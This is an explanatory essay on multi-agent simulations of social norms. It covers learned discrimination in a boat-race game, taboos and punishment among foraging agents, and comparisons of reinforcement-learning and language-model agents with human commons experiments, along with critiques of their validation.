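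The learner's companions come from a community of 20 bots. The researchers had trained each bot either to paddle with everyone or to flail with everyone, and then stopped its training. Ten bots are purple and ten teal, and ten paddle and ten flail. The experiment changes only how many of the paddlers are purple, from none to ten, which gives eleven communities. With eight purple paddlers, for example, 80% of purple bots and 20% of teal ones cooperate by paddling. A learner choosing at random would meet a paddler half the time in every community, so differences between learners can't come from some communities having more paddlers.

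The researchers used two learning algorithms, V-MPO and the older A3C, each with and without an LSTM for memory, which made four architectures. They trained one purple and one teal learner for each combination of architecture, community and number of races, 176 in all. Each learner then played 50 test episodes with unfamiliar bots whose colour had nothing to do with their behaviour, so any preference for a colour was a habit from training.

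They measured it by counting how often the learner shared a boat with each kind of bot. If $P_{pc}$ is the count for purple cooperators, $P_{td}$ the count for teal defectors, and so on, the discrimination index is

$$D = |P_{pc}-P_{tc}| + |P_{pd}-P_{td}| - |P_{pc}-P_{pd}| - |P_{tc}-P_{td}|$$

Suppose a learner rowed with 20 purple cooperators, 18 purple defectors, 6 teal cooperators and 6 teal defectors. Its index is 14 + 12 − 2 − 0 = 24, which means it chose mainly by colour. If the numbers of purple defectors and teal cooperators were swapped, the index would be −24. In 95% of simulated tests, an agent that always chooses by colour scores between 28 and 48, and one that chooses at random scores between −10 and 10.

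The averages were:

| Learners | First race | Last race |
|---|---|---|
| Two races, no memory | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| Two races, memory | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| Eight races, no memory | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Eight races, memory | 6.8 | 4.6 |

These figures combine learners from all eleven communities. Learners from the most biased communities often scored about as high as an agent that chooses only by colour. Those from the community with five purple paddlers, where colour predicted nothing, had a slightly negative index in the last race. They serve as the control, and their result shows that the world alone does not lead agents to choose by colour.

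Each condition has only one learner of each colour, so an index of 8 for one learner could easily be chance. The evidence that the community matters is the trend across all eleven conditions. The averages also vary less by chance than individual scores do. The design gives 44 learners for each row of the table. If they all chose at random, their average would usually be within about 1.5 of zero, so even 4.6 probably reflects some preference for colour.

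### Memory, repetition and eyesight

The first race serves as another check, because learners choose their first partner before anyone has rowed, when memory can't help them yet. In the two-race version, the index for that race was the same with and without memory. By the last race, it was about 7 points lower for the learners with memory. This supports the claim that memory reduces discrimination, although Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found that no architecture came close to the aware reciprocator. Even with memory, the learners behaved more like agents that choose by colour and never reconsider.

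The average for learners with memory also includes a weak algorithm. In the first race, A3C with an LSTM flailed about twice as often as it paddled, fairly close to the three-to-one ratio expected from random rowing. Reporting V-MPO separately would better show what a competent learner does with memory.

The claim that repetition reduces discrimination is less secure. Learners trained on eight races discriminated less than those trained on two, and the researchers suggest that repeated meetings weaken the incentive to discriminate. But in the first race the index also fell by half among learners without memory, which cannot remember how a partner rowed, so something else must have contributed. All learners trained for the same number of steps, so those with eight races per episode met only a quarter as many new groups as those with two. Further runs that match the number of groups would show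 whether this matters.

Some of the discrimination may also arise because the learners have trouble seeing the badge. It is four pixels in the middle of a 16-by-16-pixel figure, and the researchers acknowledge that colour is more noticeable. If a larger badge lowered the index in the last race, that would show that the learners had partly failed to see who was who.

The index rose roughly in proportion to the link between colour and behaviour, without the predicted threshold. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the learners hedge because the five bots in an episode are a small sample of the community and may not follow its usual pattern. But an agent that only maximises its average reward has no reason to hedge, since choosing the more reliable colour still earns more on average. Noisy learning is a simpler explanation. In the stag hunt above, purple is worth 0.6 more per round than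 teal when their cooperation rates are 60% and 40%, and 2.4 more when the rates are 90% and 10%. The smaller advantage is harder to detect, and the small bonus that A3C normally gives for varied actions could outweigh it. If this explanation is right, longer training and a smaller bonus should produce the predicted threshold.

The researchers also compare the gradual response to the contact hypothesis in psychology, the idea that people become less prejudiced when they meet others who contradict a stereotype. That comparison would be much less interesting if noise caused the gradual response.

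Inside this world, a stronger link between colour and behaviour during training does cause learners to choose more by colour afterwards. The experiment can't show how such a link comes about, because the researchers assigned it. The bots also never change, whereas people whom employers turn away may lose the chance to gain skills, so discrimination could create the difference between groups that it relies on.

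### A poisonous berry and a pointless taboo

Koster and colleagues used the same approach to study "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Many societies, for example, forbid harmless foods or dictate who may wear a skirt. Such rules take effort to follow and enforce, so it seems a society would do better without them.

In the simulated world, eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, look for berries of 24 colours. Berries are plentiful, and each is worth 4 points. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes 100 steps to act. It then reduces the value of any berry the agent eats to 1 point. By that time the agent has eaten many other berries, which makes it hard to learn which one caused the loss.

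Agents can also fire a punishing beam. In two of the three conditions, an agent that eats a forbidden berry changes colour in the eyes of the others, though not in its own. The mark disappears once another agent has punished it. A hit has these effects:

| Target | Points for the punisher | Points for the target | Points for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

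The first condition has no forbidden berries, so nobody is marked. In the second, pink berries are taboo, which is the important rule. The third adds a taboo on berries of one harmless colour. The program sets what is taboo and who is marked, while agents have to learn to enforce the taboos and comply with them. Koster and colleagues compare this arrangement to medieval Iceland, where an official declared what the law was and ordinary people enforced it.

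Agents without rules never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with either set of rules learned to avoid it because punishment soon followed the mistake. Their groups also scored more points than groups without rules, even after subtracting the points lost through punishment. For a while, the groups with the pointless taboo scored highest.

Koster and colleagues attribute this to practice. An agent has to learn to notice a marked agent, catch up with it and hit it, and these skills are the same whichever rule the marked agent broke. But agents have to learn to avoid each colour of forbidden berry separately. A second taboo produces more offenders early in training, so agents get better at punishing sooner. Reliable punishment then makes it easier to learn which berries to avoid, including the poisonous one. Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than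 agents with one.

*Legible Normativity* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019), which presents an earlier model, argues for another explanation: silly rules make a society's norms easier to read, because members get more chances to see whether the group enforces its rules. This makes the group more robust when confidence in enforcement is shaken. In that model, punishing is a single action that needs no practice. A pointless rule can therefore help a group for more than one reason, and observing the benefit is not enough to tell which reason explains it.

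### The size of the benefit

Koster and colleagues trained 15 populations in each condition with rules and divided training into ten stretches of 100 million steps. The pointless taboo significantly increased the group's returns in the fourth, fifth and sixth stretches, and the first two of these increases remained significant after correction for ten comparisons. The researchers report t-tests, which do not express the benefit in points, but with 15 populations per condition, multiplying *t* by $\sqrt{2/15}$ gives the difference in standard deviations. If returns are roughly normally distributed, this difference can be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen population with the extra taboo outperforms one without it.

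| Stretch of training | *t* | Difference in standard deviations | Chance of doing better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 3.94 | 1.4 | 85% |
| Fifth | 3.26 | 1.2 | 80% |
| Sixth | 2.43 | 0.9 | 73% |

These differences are large, but 15 populations are too few to estimate them precisely. A 95% interval for the first runs from about 0.6 to 2.2, and choosing the stretches with the clearest results tends to exaggerate the differences. The benefit was also temporary, because once agents with one taboo had learned to enforce it, they had little to gain from extra practice, while the pointless rule still had a drawback.

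One advantage of the extra taboo may have lasted longer. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) report in the preprint of the same study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, that some populations with only the important rule relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but no population with the extra taboo did.

### Evidence for the practice explanation

Koster and colleagues tested what individual agents had learned by copying them at 20 points in training. They put each copy, with learning turned off, in a room containing only one berry or one marked agent. Copies of agents trained with the extra taboo approached the poisonous berry less readily and punished the marked agent sooner. This is good evidence that the taboo changed both skills, since nothing else in the room could have influenced the copies.

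Showing that one skill led to the other is harder. Among the 15 populations with only the important rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). With both taboos, the correlation was −0.39 and could be due to chance. The researchers note that such correlations may mislead, and they repeated the analysis with the single-object tests and got −0.86 and −0.46. However, a population that learns quickly in general would do well at both skills in these tests too.

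In the preprint, Köster and colleagues also tested three predictions. The extra taboo should help more when there are more players, because offenders are easier to find. It should also help more when there are more colours of berry or the poison takes longer to act, because agents then have more trouble identifying the poison on their own. All three changes affected the benefit, and the researchers write "as predicted" each time. But their test can show only that the benefit differs between settings, not that it rises. The benefit rose unevenly with group size and was largest with eight players, the number in the original experiment, rather than with nine or ten. The group-size test covered 68 populations in ten combinations of rule and group size, or about seven per combination, so the unevenness may be noise. A test for a steady upward trend would fit the prediction better.

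*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines whether people who watch others punish violations of some norms learn an abstract rule that they then apply to violations of other norms.

### Does the reward for punishing build the result in?

Agents unsurprisingly learn to punish, because the environment gives them 15 points for hitting an offender, nearly as much as for eating four berries. Koster and colleagues call this reward "hefty" and say they have not shown why punishment would evolve. But the reward is the same with one taboo as with two, so it cannot by itself explain the difference between the two conditions.

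It could still determine how large that difference is. An agent loses 20 points when it fires and gains 35 if it hits a marked agent, so it gains points overall from punishing if more than 57% (20/35) of its hits land on marked agents. If a hit brought in only 25, agents would need to be right more than 80% of the time. At 20 or less, punishing would never gain them points overall, so they would have no reason to learn it, and an extra taboo could not help them practise. A very large reward might make them learn so quickly from one taboo that a second would add little.

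The benefit probably depends on punishment being worthwhile but difficult. Training populations with rewards of 20, 25, 35 and 60 would show how wide a range of rewards produces it. If the benefit appeared only near 35, the study would show that pointless rules can have this effect but would give little reason to expect it in most societies.

### When prejudice is an input

Learners in the boat race started without a preference for either colour. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) instead built prejudice into their agents and studied what kind of society would result.

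The agents exchange yes-or-no opinions on a set of issues, and each keeps an estimate of how much it can trust every other agent. They learn by a statistical rule and receive no rewards. Agreement increases trust, and agents move towards the opinions of those they trust and away from the opinions of those they distrust. Each agent also belongs to group A or B, a label unrelated to the issues. A prejudiced agent adds an amount *b* to its perceived agreement with a speaker from its own group and subtracts *b* for a speaker from the other. For example, if an agent mildly disagrees with a statement, at −0.3, and *b* is 0.5, it perceives agreement of 0.2 when the speaker is from its own group, and trusts the speaker more. It perceives agreement of −0.8 when the speaker is from the other group, and trusts the speaker less.

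The researchers varied *b* and the share of prejudiced agents over a grid of 300 by 300 settings, with 100 agents and two runs at each. They found four collective states:

- With little or no prejudice, the population split into two hostile camps, each containing members of both groups.
- When prejudice was common enough, the camps coincided with the groups, and members of different groups held opposing opinions.
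- When prejudice was strong but many agents had none, trust followed the groups but opinions did not.
- When agents favoured the other group, they distrusted their own, and neither trust nor opinions settled into consistent camps.

Comparison with the control, in which *b* is zero, shows that prejudice influenced only who belonged to the camps, not whether the camps existed. Without this control, a researcher could have blamed prejudice for their existence.

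The grid also separates the strength of prejudice from its prevalence. Opinions were scored from −1 to 1 on how closely they followed group membership. The score was about 0.6 with *b* at 0.5 and every agent prejudiced. With *b* at 1 and half the agents prejudiced, it was 0.03 and stayed there in a run 2,000 times longer, because the unprejudiced half kept up disagreements unrelated to the groups.

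The model used by Caticha and colleagues assumes prejudice, so it can show how a given amount affects a population but not how prejudice arises. The boat race concerns how an individual acquires it. Caticha and colleagues also report that a simpler learning rule did not lead to discrimination, so the result depends on how agents learn as well as on what they are prejudiced about.

### When agents already know the norm

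Evolutionary models can similarly treat norms as ready-made strategies that compete. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) builds on a theory by Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay and applies it to two drivers who meet at a junction. If both stop, each gets 3. If only one goes, that driver gets 3.5 and the other gets 1. If both go, they crash and get 0. Each driver sees a signal, and a norm is a rule for how to respond to it and what to expect of the other driver. With two signals and two actions, there are four possible responses and four possible expectations, which combine into 16 norms.

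Suppose the signals tell both drivers to stop in half of all meetings, and only one in the other half. A driver who sees "stop" then knows that the other driver sees it too with probability 2/3. Stopping is worth 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 1 = 2.33, and going is worth 2/3 × 3.5, which is also 2.33, so the driver gains nothing by disobeying. Drivers who obey get 2.625 on average, compared with 2.33 in the equilibrium where they choose at random without a signal. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

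In Puelma Touzel's model, a norm spreads if those who follow it earn more than average:

$$\dot x_n = x_n\,(f_n - \bar f)$$

Here $x_n$ is the share of the population that follows norm $n$, $f_n$ is its followers' payoff, and $\bar f$ is the average payoff. From most starting points, the population comes to obey the signal. When it is less common for the signals to tell both drivers to stop, the reverse norm, going on "stop" and stopping on "go", can also take over if enough drivers follow it at the start.

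This norm is arbitrary in a different sense from a taboo on harmless berries. Either meaning of the signal would do, but drivers benefit from agreeing on one. More importantly, Puelma Touzel assumes that drivers can follow any norm perfectly from the start, so a pointless rule could not help by giving them practice.

### Designing an intervention

A good intervention changes one thing at a time. The boat race does this by keeping the numbers of cooperators and purple bots fixed. Adding a second taboo changes several things at once, since it produces more marked agents, gives punishers more reward, and makes one more colour of berry risky to eat. To isolate the effect of practice at punishing, a modeller could keep only the important rule and mark additional agents at random, as often as the pointless taboo would have marked them. Random marks might confuse agents about which berries to avoid,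 so the fairest measure would be how quickly they learn to hit a marked agent in an empty room.

Researchers can also isolate a cause by changing the agents. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) varied the components of language-model agents one by one. The agents placed more trust in someone who had punished a wrongdoer only if they first reasoned explicitly about their partner. Making punishment private then reduced the rate of punishment by 16%, which the paper attributes to concern for reputation.

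When agents already know many human norms, experimenters also need to control the content of the norm. *NormGym* (2026) places a newcomer in a community with a hidden rule, one of 50 invented rules about matters such as who may enter which area. Because the rules are artificial and come in closely related variants, the newcomer is less likely to succeed by recalling a familiar custom.

Before training, the modeller should write down a prediction that includes the shape of the expected effect, and choose a test for it. The prediction of a threshold in the boat race was useful because the results could contradict it, and they did. "More players will change the benefit of the taboo" would be too weak, because almost any uneven result would confirm it. A better prediction would be that the benefit between 300 and 600 million training steps rises with each added player, which a trend test could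 check.

Finally, the experiment needs a control that should show nothing. For the pointless taboo, there are at least two:

- Label a harmless berry as taboo in the program, but leave agents that eat it unmarked. Returns should match those with the important rule alone.
- Start with agents that already punish offenders reliably. If practice explains the benefit, adding the pointless taboo should no longer raise returns.

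Using the same random draws in every condition makes small differences easier to see. Caticha and colleagues did this by giving populations in the same batch the same sequence of speakers, listeners and issues. Sharing draws helps less with deep learning agents, because their training runs soon diverge after a small change, so studies that use them need more seeds. If a taboo that marks nobody appears to raise returns as much as the real one, the modeller has measured the variation between seeds or has a bug in the code.

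## Comparing simulated agents with people

Changing one feature of a simulated world can show why the agents behave as they do. To find out whether people behave the same way, and for the same reasons, researchers need data from people. Those data can support a model at several levels, illustrated here with five people who share a river and an orchard:

| Level of match | Example | What could still be wrong |
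|---|---|---|
| Qualitative pattern | Real and simulated groups both run out of apples | The causes may differ |
| Response to a change | Both clean more once everyone can see who cleans | The size of the effect, or the reason for it |
| Individual behaviour over time | Simulated members work, rest and return to work when real ones do | The resemblance may end when the rules change |
| Prediction of new data | A model fixed in advance gives the harvest of groups nobody has studied yet | The new groups may be too similar to the old ones |

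A model can match human behavior well at one level and badly at another. Suppose five people each spend 20% of their time cleaning, while in the simulation one agent cleans constantly and four never do. The average is the same and the harvest may be too, but no agent behaves like any of the people. A model can also easily reproduce a pattern without explaining it. A program that always walks to the nearest apple would empty the orchard too, but it wouldn't explain greed.

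### People harvesting a commons

Researchers had people play spatial commons games years before anyone trained deep learning agents in one. *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, 2010) describes a large experiment that Janssen ran with Robert Holahan, Allen Lee and Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources. Groups of five people moved markers around a 29 × 29 grid and collected tokens worth 2 cents each. Tokens grew back faster where more of them remained. The grid started with 210 tokens, and each period lasted four minutes. A group that collected all the tokens at once would end up with only slightly more than 210, while a group that kept the grid half full and cleared it just before the end could expect about 665.

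The 165 participants formed 33 groups, each of which played six periods. In three periods, members could neither talk nor punish. In the other three, they could exchange text messages before the period, fine each other during it, or both. Fining someone cost the punisher one token and the target two. Some groups started with the restricted periods and others ended with them.

Groups that started without either option emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and did so faster in the second and third periods than in the first. Messages helped a great deal, and many groups used them to agree that nobody would harvest for a set time, so that the tokens could multiply. The researchers' regression implies that a group that first played without either option would harvest about 289 tokens in the first period, 269 in the third, and 407 in the first period with messages. Groups that had messages first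 did not harvest significantly less after losing them.

Fines alone did not help. According to the article, earnings before deducting fines fell when fines became available, but its regression shows almost no effect on the harvest (an increase of 4 tokens, with a standard error of 22). Players who were fined slowed down if their group had been able to talk, but otherwise behaved like everyone else. The researchers suggest that an unexplained fine is hard to interpret because it could be about how much a player took, where, or how fast. Groups that had used both fines and messages harvested less once both were removed, possibly because the fines had damaged their agreements.

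People also created territories. In *TURFS in the lab* (Janssen and Ostrom, 2008), groups could talk face to face, and they informally agreed to divide the space and harvest more slowly. Participants who had already played a version with private property made effective rules sooner, but their rules imitated that system. Newcomers needed another round to reach the same level of resource use and invented more varied rules. In a related experiment, reported in *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, 2008), half of the participants paid to replace open access with private property.

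### The same pattern for different reasons

Janssen and Ostrom's participants resembled the agents in Perolat and colleagues' simulated orchard in that both exhausted the resource and both formed territories. But the agents held territory by removing rivals from the game, while the participants agreed on boundaries. Such a model would be a poor guide to what happens when a village loses its meeting hall, because the agents had no way to talk to each other in the first place.

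Fines also had similar results for agents and people, but perhaps for different reasons. The ordinary selfish agents that Hughes and colleagues trained could fine each other and still failed to protect their apples, much like people who could fine each other but not talk. The people may have failed because they did not understand what the fines were for, and the agents because offenders could keep eating after being fined. An experimenter could test this by attaching a reason to each fine, such as "you harvested here too soon", in both the human game and the simulation. If the reason helped people but not agents, the original similarity would have been a coincidence.

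Janssen's participants also depleted the resource sooner. They did so on their first attempt, while the agents in the orchard needed about 900 episodes of practice. The agents' peaceful phase before the collapse has no obvious counterpart in the human experiment, though it may be comparable to a period when people have not yet learned how to fish.

### Reputation in Clean Up

A better test makes the same change for both people and agents. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test in Clean Up, a game where apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean the river. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* presents the same experiment with a revised interpretation, so it is not a replication.

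The participants were 120 people with an average age of 21.5, recruited through a university psychology department. They played in 24 groups of five and earned money for their points. After a tutorial, each group played seven two-minute episodes in each of two conditions, with the order reversed for half of the groups. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each one had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, all the other players were lavender, and people saw only their own bar.

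The researchers trained 120 agents for each condition. An agent's reward consisted of what it earned in the game, $r_e$, minus a penalty for cleaning more or less than the group average:

$$r = r_e - \alpha\max(\bar c - c,\,0) - \beta\max(c - \bar c,\,0)$$

Here $c$ is the agent's recent cleaning and $\bar c$ is the group's average. At every step, the program multiplies $c$ by 0.97 and adds 1 if the agent has just cleaned. The weight α was between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20, so the penalty for being below the average was about 15 times the penalty for being above it by the same amount. McKee and colleagues interpret this as a concern for reputation. In the anonymous condition, they added a lot of noise to the agents' information about who had cleaned.

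People and agents both cleaned more and collected more apples in the identifiable condition. Among both people and agents, group members also took turns going to the river more often, and their cleaning areas overlapped more, so they were not dividing the river into territories. Groups that took turns more had larger harvests.

The papers report each difference as an *F* ratio, which is hard to compare by eye. Dividing *F* by the sum of *F* and its error degrees of freedom gives partial eta squared, the share of the remaining variation that the condition accounts for:

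| Difference in the identifiable condition | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| More cleaning | 39% | 78% |
| Larger group return | 22% | 87% |
| Less territorial cleaning | 31% | 58% |
| More turn-taking | 9% | 71% |

All four differences go in the same direction for the agents and the people, but the condition had a much larger effect on the agents, especially on turn-taking. The agents' percentages come from only one trained population per condition, so other training runs might have given different results.

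### How much the reputation reward explains

Some of the agreement comes from the design. The agents' extra reward depends on what they know about each other's cleaning, and the anonymous condition disrupts that information, so the decline in cleaning is unsurprising. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior* concludes that the agents were not simply rewarded for altruism, because the penalty ended up small compared with the reward from apples. That is right but incomplete, because a small penalty can still have a large influence, just as drivers who pay few speeding fines may be driving slowly because of the fines.

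The formula encourages turn-taking, although it has no term for turns. An agent that cleans for 50 steps in a row reaches a value of about 26 for $c$, but after another 100 steps in the orchard the value falls to about 1. If others have been cleaning in the meantime, the agent is behind again and has a reason to go back. The formula therefore penalizes a permanent split between cleaners and eaters. Territories remain possible, since several agents could each clean their own stretch at the same time. A useful test would be to replace 0.97 with 0.999, so that credit for past work lasts for much of an episode, and see whether the agents still take turns.

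The 2025 paper suggests that turn-taking is easier to discover than keeping to a territory. When a player in the orchard sees a cleaner return, apples soon become scarcer, which is a clear signal to go and clean. A player exploring at random rarely stays in a small territory long enough to learn that doing so works. People do not start at random, but the paper proposes that their experience of video games encourages them to explore the whole map. This explanation is plausible but has not been tested in people. Starting each player in a separate part of the river could test it.

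The two measures of organisation may also rise and fall with the amount of cleaning. If only one person ever goes to the river, there can be no turn-taking or overlap between areas. Randomly reordering the river visits within each episode would show how much turn-taking to expect from the number of visits alone.

Other rewards could produce the same results. The 2025 paper argues that earlier models of cooperation in Clean Up, such as inequity aversion, would not predict an effect of anonymity, because their rewards don't depend on players' identities. But it infers this from the models' formulas. The human experiment changed both the colours and the bars at once, so people might have responded mainly to the public display of everyone's work. A condition with different colours but no bars would separate the two effects. If the bars mattered most, an inequity-averse agent that can no longer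 see others' earnings might clean less too.

### Different worlds and different amounts of practice

People and agents also played under different rules. In the agents' world, apples grew fastest only when the river was completely clean, and stopped growing when waste covered 32% of it. In the people's world, apples grew fastest until waste covered 30% of the river, and stopped growing at 60%. With 30% of the river covered, the chance of an apple growing back at each step was about 35 times higher for people (0.067) than for agents (0.0019). The researchers adjusted the rules because people react more slowly, and they checked that both versions were social dilemmas. Readers can reasonably compare the direction of an effect across the two worlds, but not the number of apples.

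The amount of practice differs even more. Each agent trained for 100 million steps, while a person played 14 episodes of 2,000 steps, or 28,000 in total. An agent's training would take 69 days without a break at the pace of the human game. A student arrives knowing what a river is, how to steer a character on a screen, and how it feels to be seen as lazy, while the agents have to learn even that apples are worth anything. An agent's training is therefore better compared to everything a person learned before coming to the laboratory than to the hour spent there.

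People also switched conditions within the hour and changed their behaviour, whereas each population of agents trained and played in a single condition. Differences between populations trained in different conditions can resemble the way a person adapts, but they don't show any agent adapting. Training one population on a mixture of both conditions, then testing how quickly its members adjust, would be closer to the human experiment.

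The tutorial for Clean Up taught people to move, clean, collect apples and fine each other, and the agents could do the same. Giving both the same actions makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out talking, which Janssen's experiments suggest is the most effective way people have of managing a commons. Ordinary reinforcement-learning agents can learn to send signals if the modeller gives them a channel, but they would have to invent the meaning of every signal and still could not discuss whether a rule was fair.

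### Copying people and fitting models to data

Hertz and colleagues note that researchers can use findings from people to refine agents, for instance by changing the agents' rewards or memory. Researchers can also use recorded behaviour more directly, in two main ways.

Behavioural cloning trains an agent to copy what people did. The modeller records what a person saw, $o_t$, and what the person did next, $a_t$, and adjusts the weights θ of a network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

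$$\max_\theta \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

Behavioural cloning trains an agent to predict a person's action from what that person observed, without reward or trial and error. In the Clean Up experiment, 120 people each played 14 episodes of 2,000 steps, which gives 3.36 million pairs of observation and action. But these pairs come from only 24 groups, most of them probably made up of students who have played similar games.

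Clones can reproduce small details of human behaviour, such as pauses, detours and mistakes, and they start out with human habits instead of random ones. Their main weakness is that errors add up. A clone that makes an unhuman move in 1% of steps has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without one. After a few such moves, it may reach a situation that no person was ever in, so it has no example to copy. Testing a clone one step at a time can hide this problem, so the modeller should also let a group of clones play whole episodes and compare their harvests with those of people.

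Calibration means adjusting a few of the model's settings, without changing its structure, until the output matches the data. In the reputation model, one could adjust α until the agents spent as much time cleaning as people do. Because calibrated agents still respond to rewards, they can be used to predict behavior when the rules change. The accuracy of these predictions depends on whether the reward describes what people care about. Different values of the settings also often fit the same data.

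The donation game shows the difference between the two methods. Suppose people cooperate when cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3, and each expects the other to cooperate. If guilt is the reason, its weight must be above 0.25, so 0.3 and 0.9 both fit, and the modeller cannot tell from this game which is right. When the cost rises to 2, the threshold becomes 2/(3 + 2) = 0.4, so an agent with a weight of 0.3 defects and one with a weight of 0.9 still cooperates. If people stop cooperating at the higher cost, the weight must be between 0.25 and 0.4. A clone trained on the first game would probably keep cooperating whatever the cost, because the cost never varied in its data.

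Clones are therefore most useful for situations close to the recorded ones, for example as stand-ins for people while another program learns to interact with them. Calibrated agents are more useful for situations with a new fee or a different growth rate, if the data included some variation in incentives. In both cases, the modeller should set aside whole groups for testing rather than scattered episodes, because members of a group influence each other. A harder test is to set aside a whole condition, for example by fitting the agents only to anonymous play and writing down a prediction for play in which people can be identified before looking at that data.

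### Language models as simulated people

When a language model simulates a person, the program gives it a written description of the situation, often with a personality and a record of past events, and treats the reply as the agent's decision. Such agents start with information about fishing quotas, fairness and grudges, and they can negotiate in plain language. Using a language model therefore removes two of the mismatches above, but it makes the results harder to interpret.

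*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) examined how 35 studies with interacting language-model agents compared their results with reality. Fifteen relied only on subjective judgements, such as whether the behaviour looked believable. Fourteen used judges, who were the researchers themselves, other experts, paid online workers or, in some cases, another language model. Most studies ran the simulation only once.

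Larooij and Törnberg also criticise the more quantitative comparisons for measuring the wrong thing. Researchers who simulate a social media platform usually want to know how its ranking algorithm affects users, so the agents have to react to posts when real users would. Yet many studies check whether the simulated posts are worded like real ones. Larooij and Törnberg write that no study carried out the sensitivity analysis needed to judge its reliability, although they also report that a few varied the prompts or the agents' personalities. The published version, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), likewise concludes that studies often use outcome measures "only loosely tied to underlying mechanisms".

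In OASIS, one of the reviewed simulations, agents followed an early like or dislike of a comment more strongly than people do. The model reproduces herd behaviour but would overestimate how far a false rumour spreads, so the size of an effect matters as well as its presence.

Groups of language-model agents can also match people's average choice while varying less than people do. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated an experiment in which groups choose a rule for distributing income before anyone knows whether they will be rich or poor. Human and simulated groups both preferred to maximise overall income while guaranteeing a minimum for the worst off. But the simulated groups agreed on this rule much more uniformly, and their judgements changed with the choice of language model and the language of the personality descriptions.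 A policy designer could therefore learn little from them about how many people would object to the rule.

Deck and colleagues cite a larger study that repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models. It reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Social simulations are often meant to study interactions, such as when fines work only among people who can talk to each other. The experiments had also been published, so their results may have been in the models' training data.

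### Did the agents invent a convention?

This last possibility is at the centre of a dispute about an experiment that Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli published in 2025. They paired language-model agents at random and had each choose from a set of labels. Both agents gained 100 points if their labels matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw a record of its own past rounds. With several language models, whole populations came to use a single label. Flint Ashery and colleagues described this as a social convention that had emerged spontaneously.

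Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise two objections. First, they say that when two agents match, the program reduces their options to the label they have just used, which makes the next match more likely whatever the language model does. Their second objection is data leakage. Social scientists have studied such naming games for years, so an agent could be repeating what its training data said about how these games end.

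To support the second objection, Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 language models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory. Most models identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer predicted that the whole population would converge, though many did. Disguising the labels does little to stop models from recognising the game, since its structure stays the same.

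In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) accept that leakage is an important concern that may hinder some experiments. They maintain that researchers can still study real self-organisation among language models, and that the dynamics depend on the model. They had also argued in the original study that the payoffs are the same for every label, so knowing the theory does not tell an agent which label to choose.

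Both sides are partly right, because they are addressing different claims. A model trained on text about coordination games has already learned that repeating a successful choice is sensible, so the experiment is weak evidence that language models discover conventions for themselves. But the training text does not contain the answer to whether this particular population will settle on F or J. That outcome must come from the agents' interactions, a built-in preference for one letter, or both. Barrie and Törnberg's test is also limited, because a model that recognises a game when asked about it may not use that knowledge while playing.

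Running the program with agents that pick at random from their remaining options would show how much convergence comes from the code alone. Another experiment could use a game that looks like the familiar one but rewards agents for choosing *different* labels after every third match. Agents that follow the textbook strategy would keep repeating their successful choices and lose points, while agents that respond to their own history should adjust. Barrie and Törnberg would prefer an entirely new game, but they acknowledge that it would also need to be useful for understanding people.

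They add that leakage also affects people, citing research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the equilibrium of a coordination game. A reinforcement-learning agent with random initial weights does not have this problem, because it learns everything it knows about conventions in the simulation.

### Language models in an energy commons

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in a situation much like Janssen's grid. Four copies of the same model each manage a household that produces surplus electricity by day and needs some at night. They can store energy privately, add to or draw on a shared reserve, or use less. The reserve replenishes fastest at an intermediate level and slowly when nearly empty. Each agent has instructions to keep its own power supply going, and the agents cannot communicate.

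The researchers kept demand constant and varied how fast the reserve could recover. Agents based on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve as long as demand did not exceed its maximum rate of recovery. When demand was 20% above that rate, the agents' requests in the first twelve rounds averaged 1.21 times the maximum recovery. The reserve dropped below its most productive level by rounds five to seven, which reduced the agents' own later supply.

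The study usefully compares the language models' results with two calculated benchmarks. In one, a planner maximises the value of the service to the whole group. In the other, each household acts in its own interest. With a discount factor of 0.95, even the selfish households sustain the reserve. The language models' results looked more like those of selfish households that care less about the future, which suggests short-sightedness more than selfishness. This is more specific than finding that the agents overused the resource, and studies of learning agents could use the same method.

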